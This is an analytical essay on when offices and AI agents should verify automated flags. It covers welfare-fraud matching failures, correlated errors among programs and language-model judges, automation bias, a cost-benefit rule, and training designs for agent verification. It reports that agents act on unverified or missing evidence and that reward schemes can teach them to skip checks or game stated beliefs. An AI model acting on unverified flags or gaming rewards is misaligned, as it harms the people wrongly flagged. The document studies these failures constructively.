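
In each of the four government cases, an office acted on a flag before it had looked at a second source of evidence.

| Case | What the flag showed | What the office inferred | Check it skipped or postponed | Who had to prove the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Annual income did not fit fortnightly reports | Undeclared earnings in particular fortnights | Employers' pay records | The recipient |
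| MiDAS | Quarterly wages did not fit weekly claims | Paid work in those weeks and an intent to deceive | Weekly wage figures and contact with the claimant | The claimant |
| UK Child Benefit | No record of a return flight | The family had emigrated | HMRC's own payroll records | The parent |
| Texas voter checks | SAVE could not confirm citizenship | The voter might not be a citizen | Proof of citizenship in the state's licence files | The voter |

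An office that skips a check leaves that work to the person it flagged, who may never open the letter about the flag.

The missing evidence was useful because it did not depend on the record that raised the flag.

### Shared causes of error

A check is independent of a flag if whatever made the flag wrong would not also make the check wrong. To judge whether a check is independent, an office has to ask how the flag might be wrong and whether the same mistake would affect the check.

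Asking the Home Office a second time about a missing return flight adds no new evidence, but an employer's payroll records can show the mistake because they don't depend on how a parent travelled.

The payroll check is not independent of every error, however. Suppose a mother's claim file contains a stranger's National Insurance number, which British tax and benefit offices use to identify people. An official who searches the payroll system with that number will learn whether the stranger, rather than the mother, has a job. To catch the mistake, the official has to compare something else, such as the name and date of birth.

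The correlation between two checkers' errors measures how much they tend to go wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. If each checker errs with probability *e* and the correlation is *r*, the probability that both err is

*e*² + *re*(1 − *e*).

For two checkers that each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation | Both are wrong | Wrong when they agree | Second checker catches the first one's error |
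|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 6.0% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The second checker is right 90% of the time in every row, but its value as a check ranges from high to zero, so overall accuracy is a poor guide. An office needs to know how often the checker is right about the cases the flag got wrong.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. The system should be very reliable if the teams make different mistakes.

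In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

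Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and the paper's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed on two of those inputs.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so the programmers' having been taught together does not explain them. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, more than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, overlooked one of the ways in which they can. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

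*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It tested 48 programs, written in three programming languages by five agent systems. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

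Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and a vote easily removes mistakes that only one program makes. The worst trios still failed 419 times, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

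### Second opinions from language models

Language models also share mistakes, which matters when one model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have agreed 33% of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

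Some of that agreement is expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors than weaker ones did, even when different companies had built them. An organization that wants a reliable checker will naturally pick a strong model, whose mistakes are most likely to match those of another strong model.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two answers was better, and were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. These figures may overstate the problem, because three good judges will all be marked wrong if the benchmark's own answer is wrong. When judges err on fewer than one item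 in ten, a few such items could account for a fair share of their errors.

The same paper converts correlation into a number of independent judges. A panel of *n* judges with an average correlation of *r* is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. A panel of ten judges, made by running five smaller models with two kinds of prompt each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independence would predict fewer than one.

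Adding more models is a weak way to improve a check. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

A checker has to be accurate as well as independent, so choosing models that differ more doesn't always help. Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07). Yet a mixed panel of 11 models reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, slightly below the 93.3% of the three strong models voting alone.

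A more basic limit on checking flags about people is that models can reason independently and still share the same misleading evidence. If a payroll record carries the claimant's Social Security number but belongs to someone else, ten such models may all conclude that she has a job. Somebody has to get new evidence to discover that the record isn't hers.

### Reviewers who have already seen the verdict

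A person may offer a more independent opinion than another model would. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But people who review a flag have usually seen the machine's conclusion first, and automation bias can lead them to accept it despite contrary evidence.

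The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

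Wrong suggestions misled readers, but part of that gap may exist because correct ones helped. Still, even the most experienced readers corrected fewer than half of the machine's errors. That is about the share the earlier table gives for a second checker whose errors correlate at 0.5 with the first one's.

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Without help, they answered 49% of a set of difficult questions about SNAP correctly. On the questions that caseworkers otherwise found easiest, a wrong chatbot suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. But on the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got only 65%. (The chatbot was worth having on average. Even versions that were right only 53% to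 73% of the time raised scores by about 8 percentage points.)

The size of the bias depends on who is reviewing and why. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, perhaps because they have more reason to care about the answer than paid online volunteers do. The mammogram experiment doesn't fit this pattern well, since its readers were specialists doing familiar work.

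A benefits examiner is also a specialist, but has a long queue of cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. Michigan's consultants had proposed an arrangement with this flaw, since rejecting MiDAS's recommendation took more work than accepting it.

One way to reduce overreliance is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the machine's answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which this worked, although people liked and trusted the design less. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before they saw the AI's. Automation bias appeared in 9.0% of the general-public sample and 3.9% of the sample from the US Military Academy. These low rates are consistent with a benefit from deciding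 first, but the difference between the samples suggests that training or selection also matters.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that reviewers need enough time, the underlying evidence, and the ability to do the task without the machine. For an HMRC case, this could mean giving an official the payroll records and a neutral question, such as where this person lived between March and June. The official would write down an answer before seeing the flag. The pile should include some unflagged files, because if every file were flagged, the official could guess the machine's result.

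### A rule for one flag

A good check can still cost more than it is worth. Whether it does depends on six quantities:

- *p* is the flags' precision.
- *B* is the benefit of acting on a true flag, compared with doing nothing.
- *C* is the harm of acting on a false flag.
- *s* is the chance that the check lets a true flag stand.
- *t* is the chance that the check clears a false flag.
- *v* is the cost of the check.

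An office can ignore the flag, act on it at once, or check it and act only if it stands.

| Choice | Average value per flag |
|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 |
| Act at once | *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* |
| Check, then act if the flag stands | *psB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)*C* − *v* |

Subtracting the second value from the third shows that checking beats acting at once when

(1 − *p*)*tC* > *p*(1 − *s*)*B* + *v*.

The left side is the harm that the check prevents. The right side is the benefit lost when the check wrongly clears a true flag, plus the cost of the check. Checking also has to beat ignoring the flag, which it does when

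*psB* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)*C* + *v*.

The rule accounts for independence through *t*. If an office queries the same database twice, *t* is close to zero, and the check gains nothing even if it takes no time or money. A reviewer who defers to the machine also has a low *t*, and one who rejects good advice has a low *s*.

Precision depends on what the office concludes from the flag. MiDAS may often have been right that someone was overpaid, but most of its fraud findings were wrong. The same flag may justify a letter but not a penalty, so an office should apply the rule separately to each action it is considering.

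### The payroll check in the UK pilot

HMRC's pilot gives real values for part of the rule. HMRC investigated 4,183 matches and in 1,938 of them (46%) did not confirm that the claimant was ineligible. If all 1,938 were false flags, the payroll check cleared 527 of them, or about 27%.

Suppose first that the check never cleared anyone who had really emigrated, so *s* is 1. The check then prevented a wrongful suspension in 527 of 4,183 cases, so (1 − *p*)*t* is about 0.126. It was worth doing if it cost less than about an eighth of the harm of wrongly stopping a family's payments. HMRC counted people who never replied as ineligible, so the true precision may have been lower than 54%. This does not affect the result, because if there were more false flags, the check cleared a smaller share of them and (1 − *p*)*t* is unchanged.

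American food assistance gives a rough idea of the cost. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites one state where experienced caseworkers spent under five minutes per case checking income alone. If staff time costs £30 an hour, a five-minute check costs £2.50 and is worth doing if a wrongful suspension does more than about £20 of harm. If HMRC's check took 15 minutes, the threshold would be about £60.

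Either threshold seems easy to meet. A family with two children that waits eight weeks is about £360 short until the arrears arrive. A false flag also costs HMRC money, because staff must write letters, read documents and answer the phone. During the first rollout, HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about 23,794 cases, according to the National Audit Office.

The result is much more sensitive to *s* than to staff time. HMRC estimated that the pilot saved about £15 million by removing 2,245 people, or roughly £6,700 each. If the check had wrongly cleared 1% of the people who had emigrated, HMRC would have lost an average of about £36 per flag, far more than the cost of five minutes of an official's time. The harm of a wrongful suspension would then have to exceed about £300 for the check to be worthwhile. The loss would be smaller if HMRC flagged the same people again the following year.

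HMRC therefore had some reason to worry about giving the check to temporary staff, who might mistake a pension paid to someone in Spain for wages from a job in Leeds. But it could have limited them to clearing the most obvious cases, such as steady wages from a British shop.

Ignoring the travel data would have made little sense. With these figures, acting on every flag immediately is better than ignoring them all unless a wrongful suspension does more than about £7,700 of harm.

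### When nobody knows the precision

An office often has no reliable figure for *p*, especially when a matcher is new. It may not need an exact one. Suppose that *B* and *C* are both £1,000, a check costs £20, and the check lets 95% of true flags stand. The best choice then depends on the precision and on how many false flags the check clears. (The last row assumes that a second query of the same database simply repeats the flag.)

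| Check | False flags cleared | Ignore if precision is | Check if precision is | Act at once if precision is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent source | 90% | Below 11% | 11% to 93% | Above 93% |
| Source that shares some errors | 45% | Below 38% | 38% to 86% | Above 86% |
| Same database again | 0% | Below 50% | Never | Above 50% |

To justify a check against an independent source, an office only has to know that its flags are neither almost all wrong nor almost all right. The matcher described at the start, with a precision of 9%, would not quite justify a check, and the office should improve it or stop using it. The version with a precision of 49% would clearly need a check, and the one with 93% would be close to the point where the office can act directly.

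The range depends on the stakes. If a false flag leads to a fraud accusation that does £5,000 of harm, an independent check is worthwhile when 36% to 98% of flags are correct, so flags that are 93% correct are no longer reliable enough to act on directly.

An office can estimate the precision of a batch of flags by fully investigating a random sample of them. If 100 of 200 sampled flags are correct, the precision of the whole batch probably lies between 43% and 57%, a range narrow enough to settle the question in this example. This is the right use for the sampling that Richard Kusserow recommended in 1984. The office should take a new sample whenever the matching method changes. The Home Office made such a change when it began to search five years of travel instead of one.

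### Urgency and provisional action

Something is often lost while the office checks, and the rule so far does not account for this. If a bank suspects that a thief is emptying an account, a check that takes a day may come too late.

A holding step can sometimes prevent the loss in the meantime. Let *L* be the loss that a hold prevents if the flag is true, and *H* the harm it does if the flag is false. The hold is worthwhile when

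*pL* > (1 − *p*)*H*.

Suppose a £2,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and holding it for an hour would cause an honest customer £5 worth of trouble. On average, the hold prevents a £200 loss and does £4.50 of harm, so the bank should hold the transfer and phone the customer, even though the flag is probably wrong. Similarly, an AI agent that suspects a file is malicious can often quarantine it instead of deleting it.

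HMRC's immediate suspensions were also provisional, and the same comparison depends heavily on how many of them were correct. In the pilot, HMRC found that 61% of the people whose payments it had suspended were ineligible. For every 1,000 suspensions of a family with two children, four weeks without payment would have saved about £110,000 from ineligible families and withheld about £70,000 from eligible ones. Suspending first is therefore better unless withholding a pound from an eligible family does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as paying a pound to an ineligible one.

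In the first rollout, eligible families outnumbered ineligible ones by about three to two. If the suspensions lasted equally long for both groups, suspending first withheld more money from eligible families than it saved on ineligible ones, even counting every pound equally. HMRC eventually paid the arrears, so eligible families did not lose the money for good, but a missing payment can mean unpaid rent. If HMRC had kept paying ineligible families, it could have tried to recover the money later.

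How much harm a hold does also depends on its timing and length. A bar on voting does far more harm on election day than in July. A hold should be as small as possible and have an end date, and the office should start the check at once. If the hold becomes permanent whenever nobody replies, the office is still acting on an unverified flag, just more slowly.

### Whose harm counts

An average can hide groups for whom the flags are much less accurate, such as families in Northern Ireland who travelled through the Republic of Ireland. When HMRC restarted the scheme, it initially left out everyone in Northern Ireland. In April 2026 it brought back those who had travelled elsewhere, because their rate of ineligibility was similar to that in the rest of the UK. Splitting the flags by the likely cause of error gave HMRC a better estimate than the national or regional average.

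A check can also work better for some people than for others. For a self-employed parent, the payroll check's *t* is zero because she has no payroll record to find. HMRC needs a different source for her, such as recent bank statements, and should not treat an empty payroll search as further evidence that she has left.

The same mistake can also harm one person more than another. *Screening Out the Needy* (2026), which used records from five states, found that SNAP's work requirements disproportionately pushed out lower-income participants. Like flags, work requirements make people prove something to keep a benefit, so it seems plausible that a demand to disprove a false match would also fall hardest on people with little money or time.

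The office also chooses the value of *C*, and may have reasons to set it too low. From October 2027, American states whose SNAP payment error rate is 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits, which could cost some of them over a billion dollars a year. That rate does not count wrongful rejections of applicants as errors, as Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) notes. A state that considered only its own budget would give almost no weight to the harm to rejected applicants and would rarely find a check worthwhile.

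This is a good reason to have laws like the 1988 Computer Matching Act, which requires a check whether or not the agency thinks one is worthwhile. The rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile can help an agency choose which check to make, but it does not excuse the agency from one that the law requires.

### If every flag needs a check

One could object that checking every flag defeats the purpose of automation. A program that produces 800,000 flags saves little work if a person has to investigate each one, and Michigan's backlog shows that honest people can suffer while they wait.

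An independent check can be automated. A program can look up a claimant in a separate payroll file for very little money. What makes the check independent is where the evidence comes from, whoever or whatever does the lookup. People can then concentrate on the cases that the search leaves unresolved.

A flag is also easier to check if it identifies the specific fact in doubt. Chohlas-Wood simulated two ways of choosing which SNAP cases to review before payment. A risk score picks out cases likely to contain an error, but the reviewer then has to search for it. An AI system could instead read the file and point to a discrepancy, such as a wage that differs from the payslip. In the main simulation, review based on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined the scores with AI flags.

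That advantage partly reflects Chohlas-Wood's assumptions. He assumed that checking an AI flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an unguided check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. He also assumed that 80% of the flags would be right. The cost advantage persisted under a wide range of other assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that a real system performs this well. Such a system would also miss a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would reveal it. Michigan is already trying a similar AI tool, which helps employees review more cases before the state pays.

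When staff time is limited, an office should first make the checks that gain the most per minute. To find the gain per minute, it can subtract the right side of the first inequality from the left and divide by the minutes the check takes. A flag that could lead to a £5,000 penalty would usually come before one that could change a payment by £10.

The flags left over still don't deserve automatic action. Without a check, acting beats ignoring only if

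*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a false fraud finding does as much harm as a true one does good, making findings without checking them does more good than harm only if more than half are correct. About 15% of MiDAS's computer-only fraud findings were correct, so Michigan would have done better to make no finding in the cases it had no time to check.

### Check, hold or act

An office or AI agent that receives a flag can choose its response based on the available evidence and the harm waiting could cause. If the law requires a check, the recipient can choose only the responses in the second and third rows of the table, and the third only where the law allows a hold.

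| Response | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | The source knows the fact firsthand, the record clearly belongs to the right person, and a check would cost more than it gains | A SNAP office uses the benefit amount that Social Security itself pays the household |
| Check first | A source that does not share the flag's likely error is available, and waiting does little harm | HMRC looks for a current UK job before it writes to a parent |
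| Act provisionally and check | Waiting would allow a serious loss, and a small, reversible step can prevent it | A bank holds a transfer for an hour and phones the customer |
| Drop the flag or refer it | No separate evidence is within reach, and the precision is too low to justify action | An agent cannot open the record that would settle a refund, so it asks a person who can |

If an agent searches for evidence and finds that the record is unavailable, it has learned nothing about whether the flag is true, and the precision is unchanged. A missing record is still easy to mistake for permission to go ahead. When Lin and colleagues removed the decisive record from their test cases, the agents still acted about half the time.

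## How agents could be trained to check

AI developers already give their models written instructions to be careful with second-hand approvals and with steps that are hard to undo. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. If an agent relays an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. Passing an approval through a chain of agents does not give it more authority. Claude should check consequential approvals against the other information it has, especially if the action would be harmful or irreversible. Anthropic also reasons that pausing to ask a person is usually most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive step.

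OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026, partly because its models now "take more consequential actions in the world" (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The Spec centres on the chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which of several conflicting instructions applies. In the previous year's version (OpenAI, 2025), instructions inside a tool's output have no authority by default, so the model should not delete a file just because a web page contains an instruction to do so. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally the same. Under the new text, the model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real" even in what looks like a test, and should not get around a restriction by delegating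 the forbidden step.

Rules about who may give orders don't settle whether a tool's facts are right. A payroll match contains no instruction, so an agent could ignore every order hidden in a tool's output and still stop a woman's benefit because of a mistyped number. Anthropic's rule on relayed approvals comes closer, because a relayed approval is a factual claim that the agent can check. But written guidance is only an aim. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as conceding that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

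### Instructions and labels

The easiest way to get an agent to check is to ask it. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six of their models. The first was to compare tool results with the agent's own knowledge and the limits of the task, the second was to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and the third was to report any conflict to the user and explain the answer. The table gives accuracy when the tool was right, followed by the adoption rate when it was wrong.

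| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

The value of the instruction to compare depends on how often the tool is right, even for search, where the instruction looks best. Suppose a search tool gives correct results for 990 questions in 1,000. With the instruction, the agent would lose about 33 of those correct answers and avoid fewer than one of the 10 errors. The instruction would break even only if the tool were wrong about 30% of the time, and that figure would be higher if the agent rejected a wrong result without finding the right one.

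The instruction to verify barely reduced accuracy, but the agents still adopted most of the wrong search results. The test may understate the instruction's value, because calling the same tool again usually returned the same planted error. An agent with access to a second, independent source could have gained more from checking.

Labels helped less. The researchers attached a source or a reliability rating to the wrong search results and told the agents to take it into account. Agents adopted 70.3% of the errors marked "Low" reliability and 74.9% of those marked "High". The gap was even smaller with numerical scores, where agents adopted 71.5% of errors rated 0.10 and 73.7% of those rated 0.95. Attributing an error to Reuters rather than Reddit made almost no difference. A label like those on SNAP's data is therefore not enough by itself for these agents, which need to learn to change their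 next step when a result is unreliable.

### Retraining on wrong search results

Yang and colleagues also retrained three open-weight models with standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example runs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two responses to the same situation and trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt a task several times, scores the attempts, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

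The SFT examples included runs in which a model had resisted a wrong search result. DPO trained the model to prefer resisting an error over adopting it. GRPO rewarded correct answers, whether or not the search results were correct. The figures again show accuracy when the search results were correct, followed by how often the model adopted wrong ones.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
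|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% / 83.1% | 94.5% / 68.8% | 95.5% / 67.2% |
| SFT | 90.7% / 78.6% | 85.6% / 78.6% | 91.9% / 71.6% |
| DPO | 91.1% / 78.4% | 93.8% / 67.4% | 95.2% / 66.1% |
| GRPO | 92.1% / 80.6% | 94.7% / 71.3% | 95.5% / 68.1% |

Only DPO reduced adoption in all three models, by between 1.1 and 4.7 points, but it also slightly lowered accuracy in each. SFT increased adoption and lowered accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B. On-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's assessment of its attempts, also did worse on both measures when the researchers tried it on a fourth model.

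Training may still work despite these results, since the runs were small and larger ones might do better. The methods rewarded a model for resisting an error or answering correctly, but none gave it separate credit for looking at a second source, which an agent handling a benefit claim would usually need to do.

The models' internal activity contained some sign that a result was wrong. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's activity just after the code tool replied, and it separated correct from distorted results almost perfectly. Many of the distortions were large or had the wrong sign, which may have made them easy to detect. Pushing a model's activity in the direction associated with wrong results generally made it less likely to adopt the tool's results. But only Qwen3-30B also became clearly more accurate, and a strong push made all three models less accurate even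 when the tool was right.

### Why a reward for the right answer may not be enough

GRPO trains an agent using differences in score between attempts at the same task, but when a flag is true, the scores may not differ. Suppose an agent attempts a flagged benefit case eight times, checking the flag first in four attempts and acting at once in the others. If the flag is true, all eight attempts end correctly and earn the same score, so the agent learns nothing about checking. If the reward includes a small deduction for time, the attempts without a check score higher, and the agent learns to skip it.

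An agent can learn to check from false flags, but they may be too rare or carry too small a penalty. Suppose 95% of the training flags are true, a correct outcome earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and a perfect check deducts 0.1. An agent that never checks averages 0.95 points and one that always checks averages 0.90, so training would favour never checking. If the agent instead lost 5 points for wrongly ending someone's benefit, never checking would average 0.70 and always checking would still average 0.90. An outcome reward can therefore encourage checking if the training includes enough false flags and the reward reflects the harm of acting on them.

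An outcome reward still can't distinguish a justified action from a lucky one. The agent that refunded charge C2 after looking up C1 would have earned full marks. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the general objection in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* that a lucky guess earns as much as an answer backed by evidence, while a careful search that ends badly earns nothing. On their puzzles, the agents they trained with an outcome reward did worse on average than before training.

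One alternative is to grade each step. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded five attempts at each of 500 simulated retail tasks. A group of AI agents then marked every action as valid or invalid and wrote down why, looking for unsupported assumptions, broken rules and wrong tools. These agents could see the correct solution where one was available. The researchers used the agents' notes to train a critic that judges an action only by what the acting agent could know at the time. They then used the critic to collect successful runs and trained the acting model on those.

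With the critic's help, an 8-billion-parameter model completed 13.0% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, up from 5.2%. But it reached 12.2% when the researchers simply trained it on successful runs, so the critiques added little on these tasks. Results in other fields were mixed. The same measure rose from 5.6% to 27.8% in telecom, which had only 18 tasks, while a smaller model fell from 24.0% to 10.0% on airline tasks.

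### Searching for evidence against an action

A critic also needs to know what to look for. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that has to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. It confirms the amount and finds the guest list on the invitation. Both are correct, but one guest had cancelled by message. The assistant could have kept collecting evidence for its plan without ever opening the messages.

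Their system, BlackSwan, makes the agent look for evidence that it is wrong. It does this while the agent works and involves no retraining:

1. The agent drafts an action that would change something, and the system holds it back.
2. Before looking at anything new, the agent states what the action should achieve.
3. The agent lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, such as "someone on the invitation did not come". Each has to concern a particular part of the action, in this case the list of people to charge.
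4. The agent investigates every item without changing anything, and marks it true, false or deferred.
5. If any item is true, the agent drafts a new action. Otherwise the original one goes ahead.

The agent must finish listing its doubts before it investigates any of them, because a model that does both at once tends to raise only doubts that seem easy to settle.

The researchers tested this in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. On its harder tasks, an agent that acted without checks succeeded 58.4% of the time, and BlackSwan succeeded 84.7% of the time. The best published result for ACCORD, a system that looks for evidence in favour of an action, was 69.8%. BlackSwan and ACCORD differ in other ways too, so searching for contrary evidence may not explain the whole gap. Still, such a search suits errors like the one over the Massachusetts burial account, which confirming the bank's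 details would not have caught.

The rule for deferred items would be dangerous for flags about people. It makes sense when only acting can settle a doubt, such as whether a network call will fail. But if an agent suspects that a payroll record belongs to a stranger and can't open the file that would prove it, it may also mark the item as deferred and go ahead. The agents in Lin's tests made the same mistake when the decisive record was missing. If the action is consequential and the deferred doubt is about the central fact, the agent should refer the case instead of acting.

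### Rewarding the decision to stop looking

Sin and colleagues trained agents to recognize when they had enough evidence. In one of their puzzles, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift cups one at a time before answering. If the cylinder isn't under cup 1 or cup 3, it must be under cup 2 or cup 4. Untrained models often wrote that the cylinder could still be under several cups and then guessed anyway.

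The training works as follows:

1. The simulator knows the rules of the puzzle, so after each step it calculates the posterior, the probability of each possible answer given everything the agent has seen. Here it is one half for cup 2 and one half for cup 4.
2. From the posterior, it works out whether another look is worth more than an answer now.
3. The agent writes a line naming the answers it thinks are possible, then chooses its next action.
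4. The simulator scores the action by how well it fits that calculation. Lifting another cup scores about 0, and answering "cup 4" scores about −7, even if the cylinder is under cup 4.
5. The agent tries several turns from the same position, and training makes the better ones more likely.

The reward does not depend on the line in which the agent states its belief. An agent rewarded for matching its actions to its stated belief could earn points by writing "only cup 4 is possible" and then guessing. The agents still learned to act on what they wrote. When the evidence was insufficient and their stated belief still included several answers, the trained agents answered in 0.1% to 2.2% of turns, compared with 3% to 68% for the untrained ones.

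Agents trained this way did better than the untrained models in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of puzzles, including two sets they had never seen in training. But between 44% and 46% of the trained agents' answers still came too early, compared with between 76% and 87% before training. Often the agent had misread the evidence and wrongly believed that only one answer was left. The training changed when agents answered but did little to improve how well they read the evidence. An agent that mistakes a summary saying "authorized" for proof of authorization would presumably still act on it.

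The puzzles also have an advantage over case files, because lifting a cup always reveals the truth. The same calculation can handle unreliable evidence if the simulator includes each source's error rate. Suppose half of all flags are true, and an independent check confirms 95% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. A confirmed flag then has about a 90% chance of being true. Querying the original database again would leave that chance at 50%.

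### Rewarding a check only where it helps

An agent rewarded for every check will check everything. *LocalAgent* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same physical object. The model can send a suspicious detail to a separate program that compares textures and shapes. This program uses different visual features from the model's own, so it may catch details the model misses.

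The researchers first tested the untrained model on each training example, with and without the program's results. They labelled an example as not needing the tool if the model was right without the results, and as needing it if the model was right only with them. They then marked some examples of both kinds as uncertain, so that the model would not learn too sharp a boundary. During training, a correct answer earned most of the reward. A tool call earned a bonus if the example was labelled as needing the tool and a small penalty if it wasn't. When the final answer was wrong, a cap kept the model from making up the lost reward with tool bonuses.

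The trained model used the program on about 12% of examples and averaged 80.7% accuracy, 4.9 points above a version trained to reason without the program. It scored higher than that version on four of the six test sets and slightly lower on the other two.

Applied to flags, this labelling would bring back the problem of lucky guesses. If an agent acts on an unverified flag that turns out to be true, the case would be labelled as needing no check, even though the agent couldn't have known the flag was true.

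### A proposed training design

This proposed design combines these findings but has no experimental results of its own. An agent would work through invented case files in which it receives a flag and can act, check, refer the case to a person or drop it. A simulator with a record of how each file was made would score each decision by its expected value given the evidence the agent had at that point, using the same gains and losses as the rule for a single flag.

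For example, an agent could earn 1 point for acting on a true flag, lose 5 for acting on a false one, and lose 0.05 for each check. In this example, an independent check keeps 95% of true flags and removes 90% of false ones, whereas a copy of the original database repeats the flag. The agent acts on any flag that remains after its check.

| Share of flags that are true | Act at once | Check an independent source | Check a copy | Drop the flag |
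|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4.40 | −0.41 | −4.45 | 0 |
| 50% | −2.00 | 0.18 | −2.05 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |

In the middle row, an agent that acts at once would score −2.00 even if the flag were true. In the last row, checking would slightly lower the agent's score. The scoring therefore penalizes both acting too early and checking needlessly, and the simulator can adjust each penalty by changing the harm or the points deducted for a check.

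The files should come in pairs that look identical until the agent makes a useful check. For example, the woman on the payroll file really has the job in one version, while in the other the record belongs to a stranger whose number a clerk mistyped. If the files differed at the start, for instance because the program that writes false cases always made them shorter, the agent could learn to recognize the false cases without checking. If half of all flags were false, it could also learn to always check. To prevent this, the simulator would vary the share of true flags by drawing one file or the other from each pair more often, and give the agent a sample of earlier flags from which to estimate their precision.

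The simulator should change how reliable each source is from one batch of cases to the next. If the payroll file is always right and the address register is often wrong, the agent will memorize their names and not learn how to judge a new source. Some "high reliability" labels should also conflict with the source's record of past errors, because if every such label in training is accurate, the agent will learn to trust anyone who can write one.

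Some of the available checks should share the flag's error. An agent that checks only to look careful would choose the easiest one, such as a second database that copies the first every night, and the scoring gives no credit for that, as the table shows. But the agent might learn that the second database on the list is always the copy. The copy's position and name should therefore vary, so that the agent has to read where each source gets its data to find out which one is independent.

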